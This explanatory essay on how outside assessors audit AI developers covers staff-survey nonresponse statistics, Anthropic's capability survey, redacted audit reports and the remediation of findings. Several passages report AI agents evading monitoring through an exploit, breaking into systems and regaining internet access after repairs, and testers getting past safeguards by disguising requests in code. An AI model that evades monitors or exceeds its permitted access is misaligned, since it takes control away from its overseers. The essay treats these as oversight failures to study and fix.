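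Most of the statements were matters of opinion, so the answers did not lead directly to a particular valve or logbook. The panel made up for this by interviewing more than 700 people and having its technical consultants inspect the refineries. It concluded that BP had not made process safety a core value across the five sites, and had not built open, trusting relationships between managers and workers at Texas City, Toledo and Whiting, Indiana. An assessor of an AI developer could also combine a survey with interviews and inspections, but include more questions about events so that the survey itself produces leads.

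The choice of panel members probably also helped. They included specialists in process safety and human error, and an official of the United Steelworkers, the union that represented many of the refinery workers. Workers had more reason to trust a survey that one of their representatives had helped oversee. At an AI developer without a union, staff could elect a few colleagues to review the questions and privacy arrangements before the assessor sends out the survey.

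BP's senior executives may not have known how widespread the problem was, but managers at the Texas City refinery had received a warning about their own site. In late 2004, they hired a consultancy, the Telos Group, to study safety there. Telos surveyed more than 1,000 people and interviewed more than 100. In January 2005, about two months before the refinery exploded, it reported that many hourly workers had an exceptionally strong fear of dying on the job.

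## Working out what a survey shows when many staff do not answer

An assessor at an AI developer can use a survey to discover that a problem exists or to estimate how common it is. Self-selection, the distortion that arises when people decide for themselves whether to take part, undermines the estimate far more than the discovery. The managers at Texas City could act on the Telos Group's warning without a precise percentage, because if even a few dozen workers expected to die on the job, someone had to find out why. BP would have needed a much better estimate to decide whether the fear was worse there than at Toledo.

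### Estimating how common a problem is

Suppose an AI developer has 1,000 staff, and an assessor asks all of them whether they saw anyone skip a safety check in the past six months. Three hundred people answer, a response rate of 30%, and 60 of them say yes.

Of the 300 staff who answered, 60 (20%) said they saw a skipped check. The assessor doesn't know what the other 700 saw, so the rate among all 1,000 staff could be anywhere from 6% (60 people), if none of the 700 saw one, to 76% (760 people), if all of them did. The economist Charles Manski has long argued for reporting worst-case ranges like this one because they require no guesses about the people who didn't answer. The range still assumes that the respondents were right about what they saw.

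| Share of the 700 who saw a skipped check | True rate among all staff | Error in the 20% figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6% | 14 points too high |
| 5% | 9.5% | 10.5 points too high |
| 20% | 20% | None |
| 40% | 34% | 14 points too low |
| 100% | 76% | 56 points too low |

A short formula gives the last column:

bias = share of staff who did not answer × (rate among respondents − rate among non-respondents)

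If 5% of the non-respondents saw a skipped check, the bias is 0.7 × (20% − 5%), or 10.5 percentage points.

A low response rate biases a survey only if the staff who replied had different experiences from those who didn't. If their experiences were very different, the results can mislead even when most staff reply. Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva compared 59 studies of nonresponse in 2008 and found that the response rate was a poor guide to the size of the bias, which also varied a lot between questions in the same survey. An assessor therefore can't call a result reliable just because 70% of staff replied.

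The usual margin of error does not help either, because it treats the people who answered as a random sample. For 300 answers and a rate of 20%, the standard formula gives about ±4.5 points. At a company ten times as large, with 3,000 answers and 600 reports, the margin would shrink to ±1.4 points, but the worst-case range would still be 6% to 76%.

The assessor can safely publish that 1,000 people received the question, 300 answered, and 60 reported seeing a skipped check. If the reports are accurate, at least 6% of staff saw one. That may be enough to justify an investigation, but it doesn't show that this developer skips more checks than another.

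### Discovering that a problem exists

Now suppose someone skipped one important check and only five people know. Each of them has a 20% chance of reporting it in the survey, for instance because each has a 30% chance of answering and a two-thirds chance of mentioning the check if they answer. The chance that none of the five reports it is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the chance of at least one report is about 67%. In general, if *k* people know about a problem and each reports it with probability *p*, the chance of discovering it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

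| People who know | Each reports with probability 0.05 | Each reports with probability 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 5 | 23% | 67% |
| 10 | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 64% | 99% |

A survey can therefore be quite good at finding a problem even if it is nearly useless for measuring it. Self-selection may even help, because if worried employees are more willing to answer and each of the five has a 40% chance of reporting the check, the chance of discovery rises to 92%. However, the 20% figure in the larger example would then be too high.

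The calculation assumes that the five people decide independently, but fear of reprisal can make this untrue. Suppose there is an even chance that their manager has warned the whole team against talking to outsiders. If so, nobody reports the check. Otherwise, each person reports it with probability 0.4. Each person's overall probability is still 0.2, but the chance of at least one report falls from 67% to 46%. If all five always act together, it falls to 20%, the same as with one witness. Fear can also make each person less likely to report. People who work in different teams and answer to different managers are more likely to decide independently, which is another reason to survey the whole company.

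Silence is therefore weak evidence of safety. An assessor might start by assuming a 50% chance that somebody skipped an important check and that five people know about it. If nobody reports it, and the five decided independently whether to do so, the 50% falls only to about 25%. If there was an even chance that their manager had warned them against reporting it, the 50% falls only to 35%.

A report can also be wrong. If 2% of the 300 respondents misread the question or misremember an event, six people will report a skipped check at a company that never skipped one. Checking those six reports would take the assessor some time, but the assessor cannot learn from the company's records what the 700 people who did not answer would have said.

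### Why some people answer and others do not

Employees with a concern have a reason to answer a safety survey, while colleagues who have noticed nothing may ignore it. This tends to make problems look more common than they are. Frightened employees have a reason to avoid even a well-designed anonymous survey, and they may include the people who saw the most. Their absence makes problems look rarer. Both effects can be present at once, and no one could tell from the 300 completed questionnaires which was stronger.

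METR ran into self-selection in a study of how much AI speeds up software developers, which required them to do some tasks without AI. METR (2026) reported that a growing number of developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without it. Those developers were probably among the ones AI helped most, so METR thinks its estimate of the speed-up was too low. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who volunteered. METR concluded that its data were only very weak evidence of how much the speed-up had grown. The benefit METR was trying to measure kept people out of the study, just as fear of managers would keep staff from answering a survey about whether managers punish warnings.

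Differences in who answers can even reverse the ranking of teams. Imagine two departments of 100 people within the company of 1,000. In the first, 20 people saw a skipped check and feel free to say so. Sixty people answer the survey, including 15 of those 20, so 25% of responses report a skipped check. In the second, 40 people saw a skipped check, but most of them are afraid of their director. Forty people answer, including only four of the witnesses, so the figure is 10%. An assessor who sends investigators only to the department with the higher figure would miss the one where twice as many people saw a skipped check.

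### What reminders, late answers and weighting can repair

Reminders are worth sending because they narrow the worst-case range. Suppose that in the main example they bring in 200 more answers, 20 of them yes. The rate among respondents is then 80 out of 500, or 16%, and the true rate must lie between 8% and 58%. Reminders reach people who were busy or forgot, but they do little to persuade people who are afraid, and a fourth or fifth may make those people more suspicious.

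The assessor can also compare early answers with late ones, using only the date of each answer. In this case, 20% of the first 300 people to answer reported seeing a skipped check, compared with 10% of the next 200. If the 500 who never answered are like the late group, 50 of them saw a skipped check, and the true rate across all 1,000 staff is 13%. This assumes that people who need three reminders are similar to people who never answer. The assumption is reasonable for people who were too busy to answer, but poor for those who were afraid to, because they may differ from everyone who answered. I-Fen Lin and Nora Cate Schaeffer tested it in 1995 by comparing a survey about child support with official payment records, and found that late respondents were a poor guide to the people who never took part.

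Weighting corrects for groups that answered at different rates. Suppose the company's 1,000 staff include 200 researchers, and that the original 300 answers came from 120 researchers and 180 other staff. Forty-eight of the researchers (40%) and 12 of the others (about 6.7%) said yes. Researchers make up 40% of the respondents but only 20% of the staff, so the assessor weights each group by its share of the staff: 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 6.7%, which is about 13%.

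That is a better estimate than 20% if the researchers who answered resemble those who did not. If fear kept witnesses in the research department from answering, the department's rate will be too low, and weighting cannot correct it because payroll lists do not record who is afraid. The assessor could divide staff into finer groups, but the survey would then need background questions that threaten anonymity.

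A small random sample can do more than any of these corrections. The assessor could draw 100 names from the staff list, visit each person, and ask them to put a one-question ballot in a sealed box. If 90 vote and nine of them say yes, the worst-case range for the 100 is 9% to 19%. Sampling error adds several points on either side, but the range is still far narrower than 6% to 76%. The open survey is still better for finding a problem that only five people know about, because a random sample of 100 out of 1,000 would miss all five more than half the time.

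### The 16-person survey at Anthropic

The staff survey behind Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows how much can go wrong between collecting answers and publishing the result, though it had little to do with non-response. The key question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the job of an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools and software around it.

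Eleven of the 16 people chose the lowest answer, and Anthropic sent direct messages to the five who chose something else. It decided that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five was the employee whose missing answer Anthropic had counted as a "no", which METR criticised, so the accurate result was none out of 15.

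METR saw summaries of Anthropic's conversations with the five employees and found no sign of strong pressure. It still warned that employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a questionnaire. Even without pressure, contacting only those five is a problem. Some of the other 11 may also have misread the question, but the follow-up could only produce corrections that made the model look less capable.

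The answer options were too coarse. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 45% and one who thought it was 1% both had to choose it. Even if every employee chose it, the chance that the model could replace a researcher could still be almost 50%. METR suggested adding an option such as "less than 1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

The survey's wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. The introduction told staff that Anthropic would use their responses to rule its fourth tier of safeguards in or out. The table containing the crucial question asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

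METR treated the small sample as a minor issue, but a survey of 16 people could not have shown much. Even if Anthropic had drawn them at random from a large staff and all 16 had said no, the result would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with about one employee in six believing that the model met the threshold. If a share *p* of all staff would have said yes, the chance of drawing 16 people who all say no is (1 − *p*)^16, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 17%. With 15 answers the limit is 18%.

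For larger samples, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of people. To bring it down to 1%, Anthropic would need about 300 people who all said no. If the 132 engineers in the earlier study that Shibu describes had been a random sample and had all said no, the limit would have been just over 2%.

However, this limit on the share of staff who hold an opinion does not limit the chance that the opinion is wrong. If every employee at Anthropic underestimated the model in the same way, surveying all of them would not reveal the error. METR considered this problem more serious than the sample size. It doubted that people can judge the upper limits of a model they have barely used, and wanted Anthropic to describe what access the participants had and for how long.

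Three engineers who have spent a month trying to make the model do a researcher's job could know more about what it can do than 300 colleagues who have not, so a random sample is not the best way to answer that question. The 16 answers are better treated as a consultation with experts, and readers would then need to know why Anthropic considered these people experts and what each had tried. A consultation can support a judgement about capability, but it should not have been the main support for a conclusion about catastrophic risk.

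### The productivity polls

The Indian Express reports that users of Anthropic's most capable internal model put their productivity at about 12 times normal in informal Slack polls, double the gain staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae, METR distrusts the polls partly because people answered with little effort and because a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the whole company.

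Self-selection may also skew the results. Employees who found the new model unhelpful may have gone back to an older one, so a survey of the new model's users would miss them. Enthusiasts have more reason to vote in an informal poll than colleagues who barely notice a difference.

Averages of such answers can mislead as well, because a few people give very high figures. *The Memo* (lifearchitect, 2026) quotes productivity estimates from Anthropic's documentation for Opus 4.6, which ranged from a 30% gain to a 700% gain. The mean gain was 152%, or about two and a half times normal productivity, but the median was 100%, or double.

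People are also bad at judging their own speed. Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?* describes a trial in which METR randomly assigned 16 experienced developers' tasks to be done with or without AI. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster, but it made them 19% slower. Afterwards, they still believed it had made them 20% faster. The trial used the coding tools of early 2025, so it doesn't measure the speed-up from today's models, but it does show that people can be wrong about the direction of an effect they have just experienced.

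METR asked a broader group of people a similar question in a survey of AI use. Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027 (METR, 2026). METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any subgroup, which METR suspects was because they had the earlier trial in mind. An early check by METR of what some respondents had published tentatively suggested that the highest answers were too high. Most people's answers were consistent with one another, but this is weak evidence that they were accurate, because respondents could all share the same bias.

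A respondent could honestly answer 12 even if Anthropic's overall progress had only about doubled, as METR estimated. If AI makes half of a researcher's job 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job takes 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12, or about 54%, of the original time, so the researcher is about 1.8 times as fast overall. Someone thinking about the half that changed may well say 12 in a quick poll. METR, as thezvi quotes it, considered the interviews and surveys consistent with a doubling but "challenging to interpret".

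If similar people answered the same question in both polls, the rise from about six to about 12 seems more informative than either number, because a constant exaggeration would cancel out. Records, such as the merged code behind Kwa's estimate, are a better check because other researchers can see exactly what they are disputing.

### The companies that did not return a questionnaire

Non-response also affects surveys of whole companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies, partly from an optional questionnaire. The questionnaire has 34 questions: 16 on whistleblowing policies, nine on safety practices and teams, six on outside testing before release, and three on internal deployment. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai completed it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports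 that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond.

The five that answered also received the five highest overall scores. On the institute's scale, where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0, they averaged about 1.8, compared with about 0.6 for the other four. An industry average based only on the questionnaires would therefore describe only the higher-scoring developers. If all five reported having a particular safeguard, the share of all nine that had it could be anywhere from 56% to 100%.

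Some of the gap in scores may come from answering the questionnaire itself. The institute counts engagement with the questionnaire as one of its 37 indicators, and a company that replies can tell the seven reviewers about good practices it has never published. A safe but secretive company would therefore score worse than it deserved. But answering does not guarantee a good grade, since Z.ai answered and scored 0.88, while Alibaba did not answer and scored 0.87.

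Giving companies credit for answering is a sensible way to raise participation. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that companies had initially shown little or no interest, and that the higher turnout "shows that they care". They may care only about their grades, but that would still be useful. An assessor should not copy this incentive in a staff survey, because rewarding or penalising individual employees would require recording who answered.

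Readers of the index have a great advantage over readers of an anonymous survey because they know who did not respond. They can look up xAI's public record, ask the company why it did not reply, and treat a refusal as information. Nobody can do this with 700 anonymous employees. But a company's answers go through people whose job is to protect its reputation, so even a complete set of nine questionnaires could leave out problems that an employee would mention.

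### Whether safety surveys predict accidents

Even a survey that everyone answered would measure what staff perceive, which may not be related to what later goes wrong. Researchers have studied this in older industries by measuring safety climate, which means employees' shared perceptions of how much priority their organisation really gives to safety. They ask employees, for instance, whether supervisors ignore rules when work falls behind schedule.

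Some of the best evidence comes from studies that measure safety climate first and count accidents afterwards. In 2000, the psychologist Dov Zohar published a study of 53 work groups at a manufacturing company. He surveyed the workers about their supervisors and then, over the next five months, recorded minor injuries that needed medical attention. Groups with a worse safety climate had more injuries, even after he adjusted for how risky their work was.

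Jeremy Beus and colleagues combined many such studies in 2010 and found that safety climate predicted injuries, but that past injuries predicted safety climate more strongly. Workers who have just seen a colleague hurt tend to rate their employer lower, so a bad score may partly reflect an accident that everyone already knows about. Safety climate also predicted injuries less well when researchers counted them over a longer period. Perceived management commitment to safety was the most reliable predictor of injuries among the subjects the surveys covered.

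Official accident counts can hide the relationship between survey results and injuries, because the fear that keeps people from answering surveys also keeps them from reporting injuries. In a 2008 study, Tahira Probst and colleagues compared official injury logs with medical claims at 38 construction contractors. Companies with a poor safety climate left 81% of eligible injuries out of their logs, compared with 47% at companies with a good one. Anyone who checked the surveys against the logs alone would have underestimated how dangerous the worst companies were.

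Most of this research concerns falls, cuts and other common injuries, because disasters are too rare to analyze statistically. BP's experience shows why what predicts minor injuries may not predict explosions. Nuclear power is a closer comparison. In 2014, Stephanie Morrow and colleagues compared staff surveys from 63 American nuclear sites with measures of plant performance. They found that survey results were linked to performance, more clearly in the same year than in the following one.

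No one knows whether a survey could predict serious incidents at an AI developer. An assessor could begin to find out by using Zohar's method of counting small events instead of disasters. The assessor could compare each department's survey score with how often, over the next six months, its agents reached the internet without permission or its staff closed an alert without investigating it. The counts would have to come from system logs rather than staff reports, because people who are afraid leave incidents unreported, as Probst's contractors did. A handful of developers with a dozen departments each would provide few data points, so it could take several rounds of surveys to learn whether a low score is a warning. Until then, a specific report that an assessor can check is more useful than a department's average score.

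## Publishing findings under commercial secrecy

An assessor who has confirmed a problem still has to describe it in public, and most access agreements let the company remove some of the facts first. Before METR published its November 2026 report on research speed, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers learned that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, but could see only part of METR's evidence for this.

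### What companies want to withhold

Anthropic says it keeps some safety information private because malicious actors could use it or because it is commercially sensitive, as with information about computing power and training. Other material raises legal problems. Much of what companies withhold is also evidence about risk.

| Material | Why a company withholds it | What it can show about risk |
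|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Rivals could copy them | Whether training rewarded cheating or taught a model to hide its reasoning |
| Model architecture | Rivals could copy it | Whether a model can reason at length without writing the reasoning down |
| Computing power | Rivals could work out the size and timing of future models | How soon more dangerous models may arrive, and how much of the total goes to safety |
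| Customer data | Privacy law and contracts protect it | How people misuse models, and how agents behave outside tests |
| Legal advice | Sharing it with outsiders can end its protection in court | What the company knew about an incident, and when |
| Security details | Attackers could use them | Whether a person or an agent could get past the safeguards |

Details of a model's architecture can be both commercially secret and relevant to safety. METR relied on confidential design details when it concluded that none of four companies' best models could reason at length in private. It could publish that conclusion without revealing the designs because the answer was the same for all four. If one model had been able to reason this way, that would have been the finding the public most needed, but naming the model might have revealed a trade secret.

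### The companies' case

Anthropic told METR that the November redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. In a statement that ETV Bharat printed, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had decided correctly, though it was still weighing the pros and cons.

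This argument is stronger than an ordinary appeal to trade secrets because it should also persuade someone who doesn't care whether Anthropic makes money. If AI developers are already moving too fast for safety work to keep up, an account of how one of them doubled its speed could help the others, including those with weaker safeguards. Nobody can take a technique back after publishing it. Even a vague description can help, since a rival who knows that a method works can stop using computing power on the alternatives.

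*How We Protect Confidential Information* (METR, 2026) warns METR staff that they can give information away just by confirming that they lack access to something, or through the name of a meeting on a room-booking display. METR also found some of the November redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

Security details can do harm more quickly. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes an exploit that METR and Redwood Research found during their summer exercise at OpenAI. Agents could have used it to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Publishing the instructions before OpenAI fixed the flaw would have helped human attackers and any agent that could read the page.

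Companies also worry that an assessor who learns how one developer trains its models could take that knowledge to a competitor. METR, for example, works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the precautions under discussion in October included having company employees watch embedded teams at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

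METR already takes its own precautions. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers evaluating a model can see its outputs. New staff practise deflecting sensitive questions in mock interviews. METR also tells staff not to comment on developers on the basis of non-public information, which deprives the public of some informed opinion.

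### METR's two security incidents

An honest assessor can still be hacked. In *Update on Security at METR*, METR (2026) describes two incidents that it considers near misses.

In March 2026, a METR researcher with no access to sensitive data was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The researcher had used AI to write the app that controlled the agents, and a flaw in the app silently switched off the login check, leaving the system open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it and asked an agent for its key to a developer's public models. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to spend about $600,000 worth of free credits that the developer had given METR. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations often involve heavy model use and strange errors, and because it received no bill for the credits.

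In early May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it. The hackers appeared to want money and may have been looking for access to the most advanced models. They used agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sent phishing messages to staff. During the same period, METR had accidentally exposed a database tool through its public website. A bug in the tool could have let outsiders see unpublished results, and METR had mistakenly stored some output from sensitive models in the same database.

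METR took the tool offline with most of its other public services after the warning, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher later found and reported the bug. The attackers had probed the tool in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or reached any non-public data. METR has since hired a security lead and moved its public applications to separate infrastructure.

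Both mistakes were basic, and a developer could reasonably cite them when deciding what METR may store. They are a much weaker reason to redact a report, because a thief who breaks into an assessor's servers gets whatever is stored there, whether or not the published version mentions it. A developer can better protect its most sensitive files by keeping them on its own premises and equipment. OpenAI did this during the monitoring exercise, when the visitors used OpenAI's devices and never took them outside.

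### The case for showing the evidence

METR's Ajeya Cotra argues for "evidence transparency", which means publishing as much of the evidence behind a conclusion as possible. Cotra accepts that readers will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but she does not want readers to have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions.

She gives three reasons for publishing findings. Developers could copy one another's safety methods, which is hard now because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially awkward. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from fast development than developers' employees do, could help debate safety standards. Outsiders could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

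Cotra's first reason depends on rivals reading the report and learning from it, which is what McCandlish fears. The two positions are compatible when rivals learn how to monitor agents, but they conflict when the same fact explains both why a model is dangerous and how to build one faster. The acceleration report contained many such facts.

METR submitted about 100 pages to Anthropic. It could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but said afterwards that the public had to rely on its judgement more than it considered ideal. This matters because METR thought that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. A second team with the same evidence might have reached a different answer. As thezvi points out, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which makes METR's finding that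 no major bottleneck would slow Anthropic within a year especially hard for the public to check.

Critics also object that the company choosing the redactions benefits from some of them. For example, Anthropic's public risk report in August left out the company's private view, which Brinsa quotes, that the speed-up from AI might be more than twofold. Competitors could not have used that admission to build anything, and readers learned of it only through METR's review.

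OpenAI redacted non-public information from the Hugging Face report by Wijk and colleagues, who also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, in The Indian Express, notes that OpenAI had limited their investigation to the week of the attack, although its agents had been breaking into systems for about two months. OpenAI covered the whole period itself, in less depth. A statement about redactions can be accurate without disclosing that nobody independent examined the other seven weeks.

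### The dispute over editorial control

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

But in mid-October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had privately sought strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies still wanted this control as late as 5 October. Reuters had also seen a contract already in use that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

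Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

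Neither reply directly contradicts the sources. Anthropic objected to the word "all" more than to the substance, and OpenAI denied wanting one particular power. But the sources were anonymous, and companies often start negotiations by asking for more than they expect to get. One source said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. A week later, Anthropic announced METR's new terms, which allow only narrow redactions.

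Those terms did not cover the November report, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it. This right comes close to editorial control. Almost everything an assessor learns inside a company is non-public, so the company can remove all the facts that support a conclusion, even though it cannot rewrite the conclusion itself.

The monitoring exercise is also an exception to the standard practice OpenAI describes. METR and Redwood published their summary of it on 22 October, and Reuters reported that they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. The exercise ended in August, before the dispute, and both organisations said they expected more transparency in future.

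### What readers can still learn

Assessors and companies have several ways to limit the damage from redactions.

| Device | What a reader can still learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A statement about redactions | Whether the assessor thinks the missing material matters, and sometimes what kind it is | The material itself, and often any removal the assessor considered minor |
| A right to object publicly | That the assessor disagrees with a removal | Whether the assessor is right |
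| A full private report and a public summary | The main findings | Most of the evidence, and sometimes the fact that the company removed anything |
| Disclosure to a government body | Little directly, though officials can check the public version against the full one | Whatever officials must keep confidential |

Statements about redactions vary a lot in quality. Lucas Sato of METR gave an unusually clear one in an online discussion of its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5. He listed what had been removed: details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report that METR had given OpenAI. He said none of it affected METR's conclusions. A reader who distrusts METR's interpretation of the model's reasoning at least knows that longer extracts exist.

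The redactions in the November report did matter, so METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It said that this table, or a note in the text, covered every redaction important to its conclusions. This is the most useful form of disclosure for readers, because they can see which conclusions rest on redacted evidence and give those less weight than the rest.

An assessor can also comment on what a company removes from its own report. For the 2025 pilot on sabotage, METR received both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could compare them. Such a comparison can't reveal information that the company left out of both drafts, such as a damaging test result kept in another file.

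The right to object probably has most of its effect before publication, because a company that expects a public complaint has a reason to drop a redaction it cannot justify well. Once the complaint is public, readers know that the two parties disagree about a passage, but they cannot see it, and the assessor cannot quote it to prove its point.

A full private report is mainly useful to the company. OpenAI received 61 pages on the flaws in its monitoring, while the public got a broad summary. Keeping instructions for exploiting a flaw private is sensible. Hiding the fact that material was redacted is much harder to defend, because readers then can't tell whether a missing subject was unimportant, free of problems or too embarrassing to publish.

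Disclosure to a government lets people the company did not choose read its safety findings. Signatories to the EU's code of practice agree to send the EU's AI Office their full safety report on a model, even if they publish only a summary. California's AI law lets developers redact the safety documents it requires them to publish, but they must describe the nature of each redaction, justify it as far as secrecy allows, and keep the original for five years. Assessors could include the same rule in their contracts. However, officials may lack the time or expertise to spot a misleading redaction, and they cannot always tell the public if they find one.

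The best combination would be an itemised statement for the public and an unredacted copy for a government body, with an expiry date on each redaction. Details of a security flaw lose most of their value to attackers once the company has fixed it. A research method loses its commercial value once rivals discover it themselves, which in this industry may take only months.

### How a report can soften without a veto

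The four companies in METR's Frontier Risk Report could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, but had no right to approve the text. According to METR's redaction statement, they removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report notes otherwise.

METR says it noted a redaction only when it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledges was a subjective judgement. Several interesting details that supported its main claims were redacted without a note. To preserve its relationships with the companies, METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and withheld some unflattering claims.

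These decisions all favour the companies, and redactions can lead an assessor to withhold more. Suppose an assessor wants to write that a company ignores alerts from its monitors, but the company redacts the incident records behind the claim. The criticism is hard to defend in public without those records, so the assessor voluntarily drops it. If the assessor then judges that neither the redaction nor the omission affects its overall conclusion, its redaction statement will not disclose a problem.

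Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that their privileged access comes at a cost. Contracts cannot remove that knowledge, but an assessor could make its effects easier to see by logging every claim it drops or softens after hearing from the company, and publishing how many there were. It could also show the log to another evaluator who does not depend on the same company for access.

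METR deserves credit for disclosing these compromises, and it stands by its conclusions. Other assessors may have made more compromises and disclosed none of them.

### A checklist for reading a redacted audit

1. What could the company remove? A right to redact "any non-public information" covers nearly everything an assessor learned inside. A right limited to a few named categories is much safer.
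2. Could the assessor disclose that the company had removed something? If the agreement forbade this, the absence of a redaction notice means nothing.
3. Which conclusions have lost their evidence? In METR's November report, readers can compare the estimated rate of progress with Anthropic's published figures, but have to take the judgement about bottlenecks largely on trust.
4. Would the missing material help a rival or an attacker? A training method might. The number of times a monitor failed last month probably would not, so ask why it is missing.
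5. What did the agreed scope exclude? Look for periods, models and teams that the assessor never examined, because no redaction will mark them.
6. Did the assessor see the evidence itself or only the company's description of it? A description may already leave out what a redaction would have removed.
7. What changed after the company read the draft? Corrections of fact are normal. Changes of emphasis and tone deserve more suspicion, especially if the assessor does not list them.
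8. Does the assessor need the company's permission to come back? If so, treat mild criticism as a possible sign of something worse, and give extra weight to any harsh criticism that survived.

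## Getting problems fixed, and requiring audits by law

OpenAI restarted its hacking tests in July 2026 after closing the gaps it had found, but its agents had regained internet access by the next day. An outsider who had attacked the repaired system before the restart might have shown that the repair was inadequate.

### What should follow a finding

When an assessor finds a problem, such as an agent that can switch off the tool that monitors it, the company should make one person responsible for the repair and give them authority over the engineers who must do it. The assessor and the company should then agree on a deadline based on how dangerous the problem is. A flaw that agents could exploit today needs a fix within days, while a new procedure for approving releases may reasonably take months.

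The company should also reply in writing. It can accept the finding, dispute it with evidence, or accept it but decline to act, in which case it should name who made that decision and explain why. American transport safety has a similar rule. When the National Transportation Safety Board makes a recommendation to the Department of Transportation, the department has 90 days to respond in writing with either a timetable or its reasons for refusing. The board cannot force the department to follow the recommendation, but the public can see when it refuses.

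Next, the assessor should test the repair with the original attack and variations on it, because a hurried patch may block only the original. If the repair fails or the deadline passes, the assessor needs the right to take the problem to the board of directors, and then to a regulator if there is one.

All of this takes longer than most assessors' contracts last. To deal with this at BP, the Baker panel recommended an independent monitor, who would report to BP's board every year for at least five years on whether the company was carrying out the panel's advice. BP appointed Duane Wilson, who had sat on the panel.

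### What companies have changed so far

Some of the clearest examples of developers fixing problems followed government tests. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined them to take control of the session. OpenAI said it fixed both within one business day. The same month, Anthropic described how government testers had got past its safeguards by disguising harmful requests in code, and said it had redesigned the safeguards to address that whole class of attack. These are the companies' own accounts, but they are specific enough to check.

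METR's reviews have mostly led to changes in documents. Anthropic corrected its account of how training had affected Claude's written reasoning, and later corrected errors in its February 2026 report. Outsiders have more trouble confirming changes in what a developer does. When METR recommended wider monitoring of Claude Code, for example, a deadline and a second measurement would have let readers check whether Anthropic followed the advice. Outsiders would also need a published retest to know whether OpenAI fixed the flaws that METR and Redwood Research found in its monitoring.

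The terms that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in autumn 2026 mainly concern access and publication. METR could retest the earlier flaws during its second assignment at OpenAI, on monitoring, if the two agree to include them in the scope.

### The White House accord

The most explicit promise to fix problems is in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight:

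1. Each company monitors what its models can do, and keeps them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and makes sure that someone deals with any problem.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from both and is responsible for seeing that the company fixes what they find.

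An assessor's findings would therefore reach the board, which is more than many earlier arrangements offered. But the accord does not specify a common auditor or testing method, and it leaves the companies to work out standards among themselves at regular meetings. As Business Standard summarises it, the accord also sets no minimum access for the auditor and no deadline for fixing problems. A company could plausibly meet the third commitment by hiring a single evaluator of its choice to answer one narrow question.

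Trump called the agreement "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, but nobody can enforce it in court. Its signatories left open the possibility that governments will later make its measures law.

### Who can require an outside assessment

At the end of 2026, no American law required a developer to admit an outside assessor. Illinois will be the first state to require it, in 2028.

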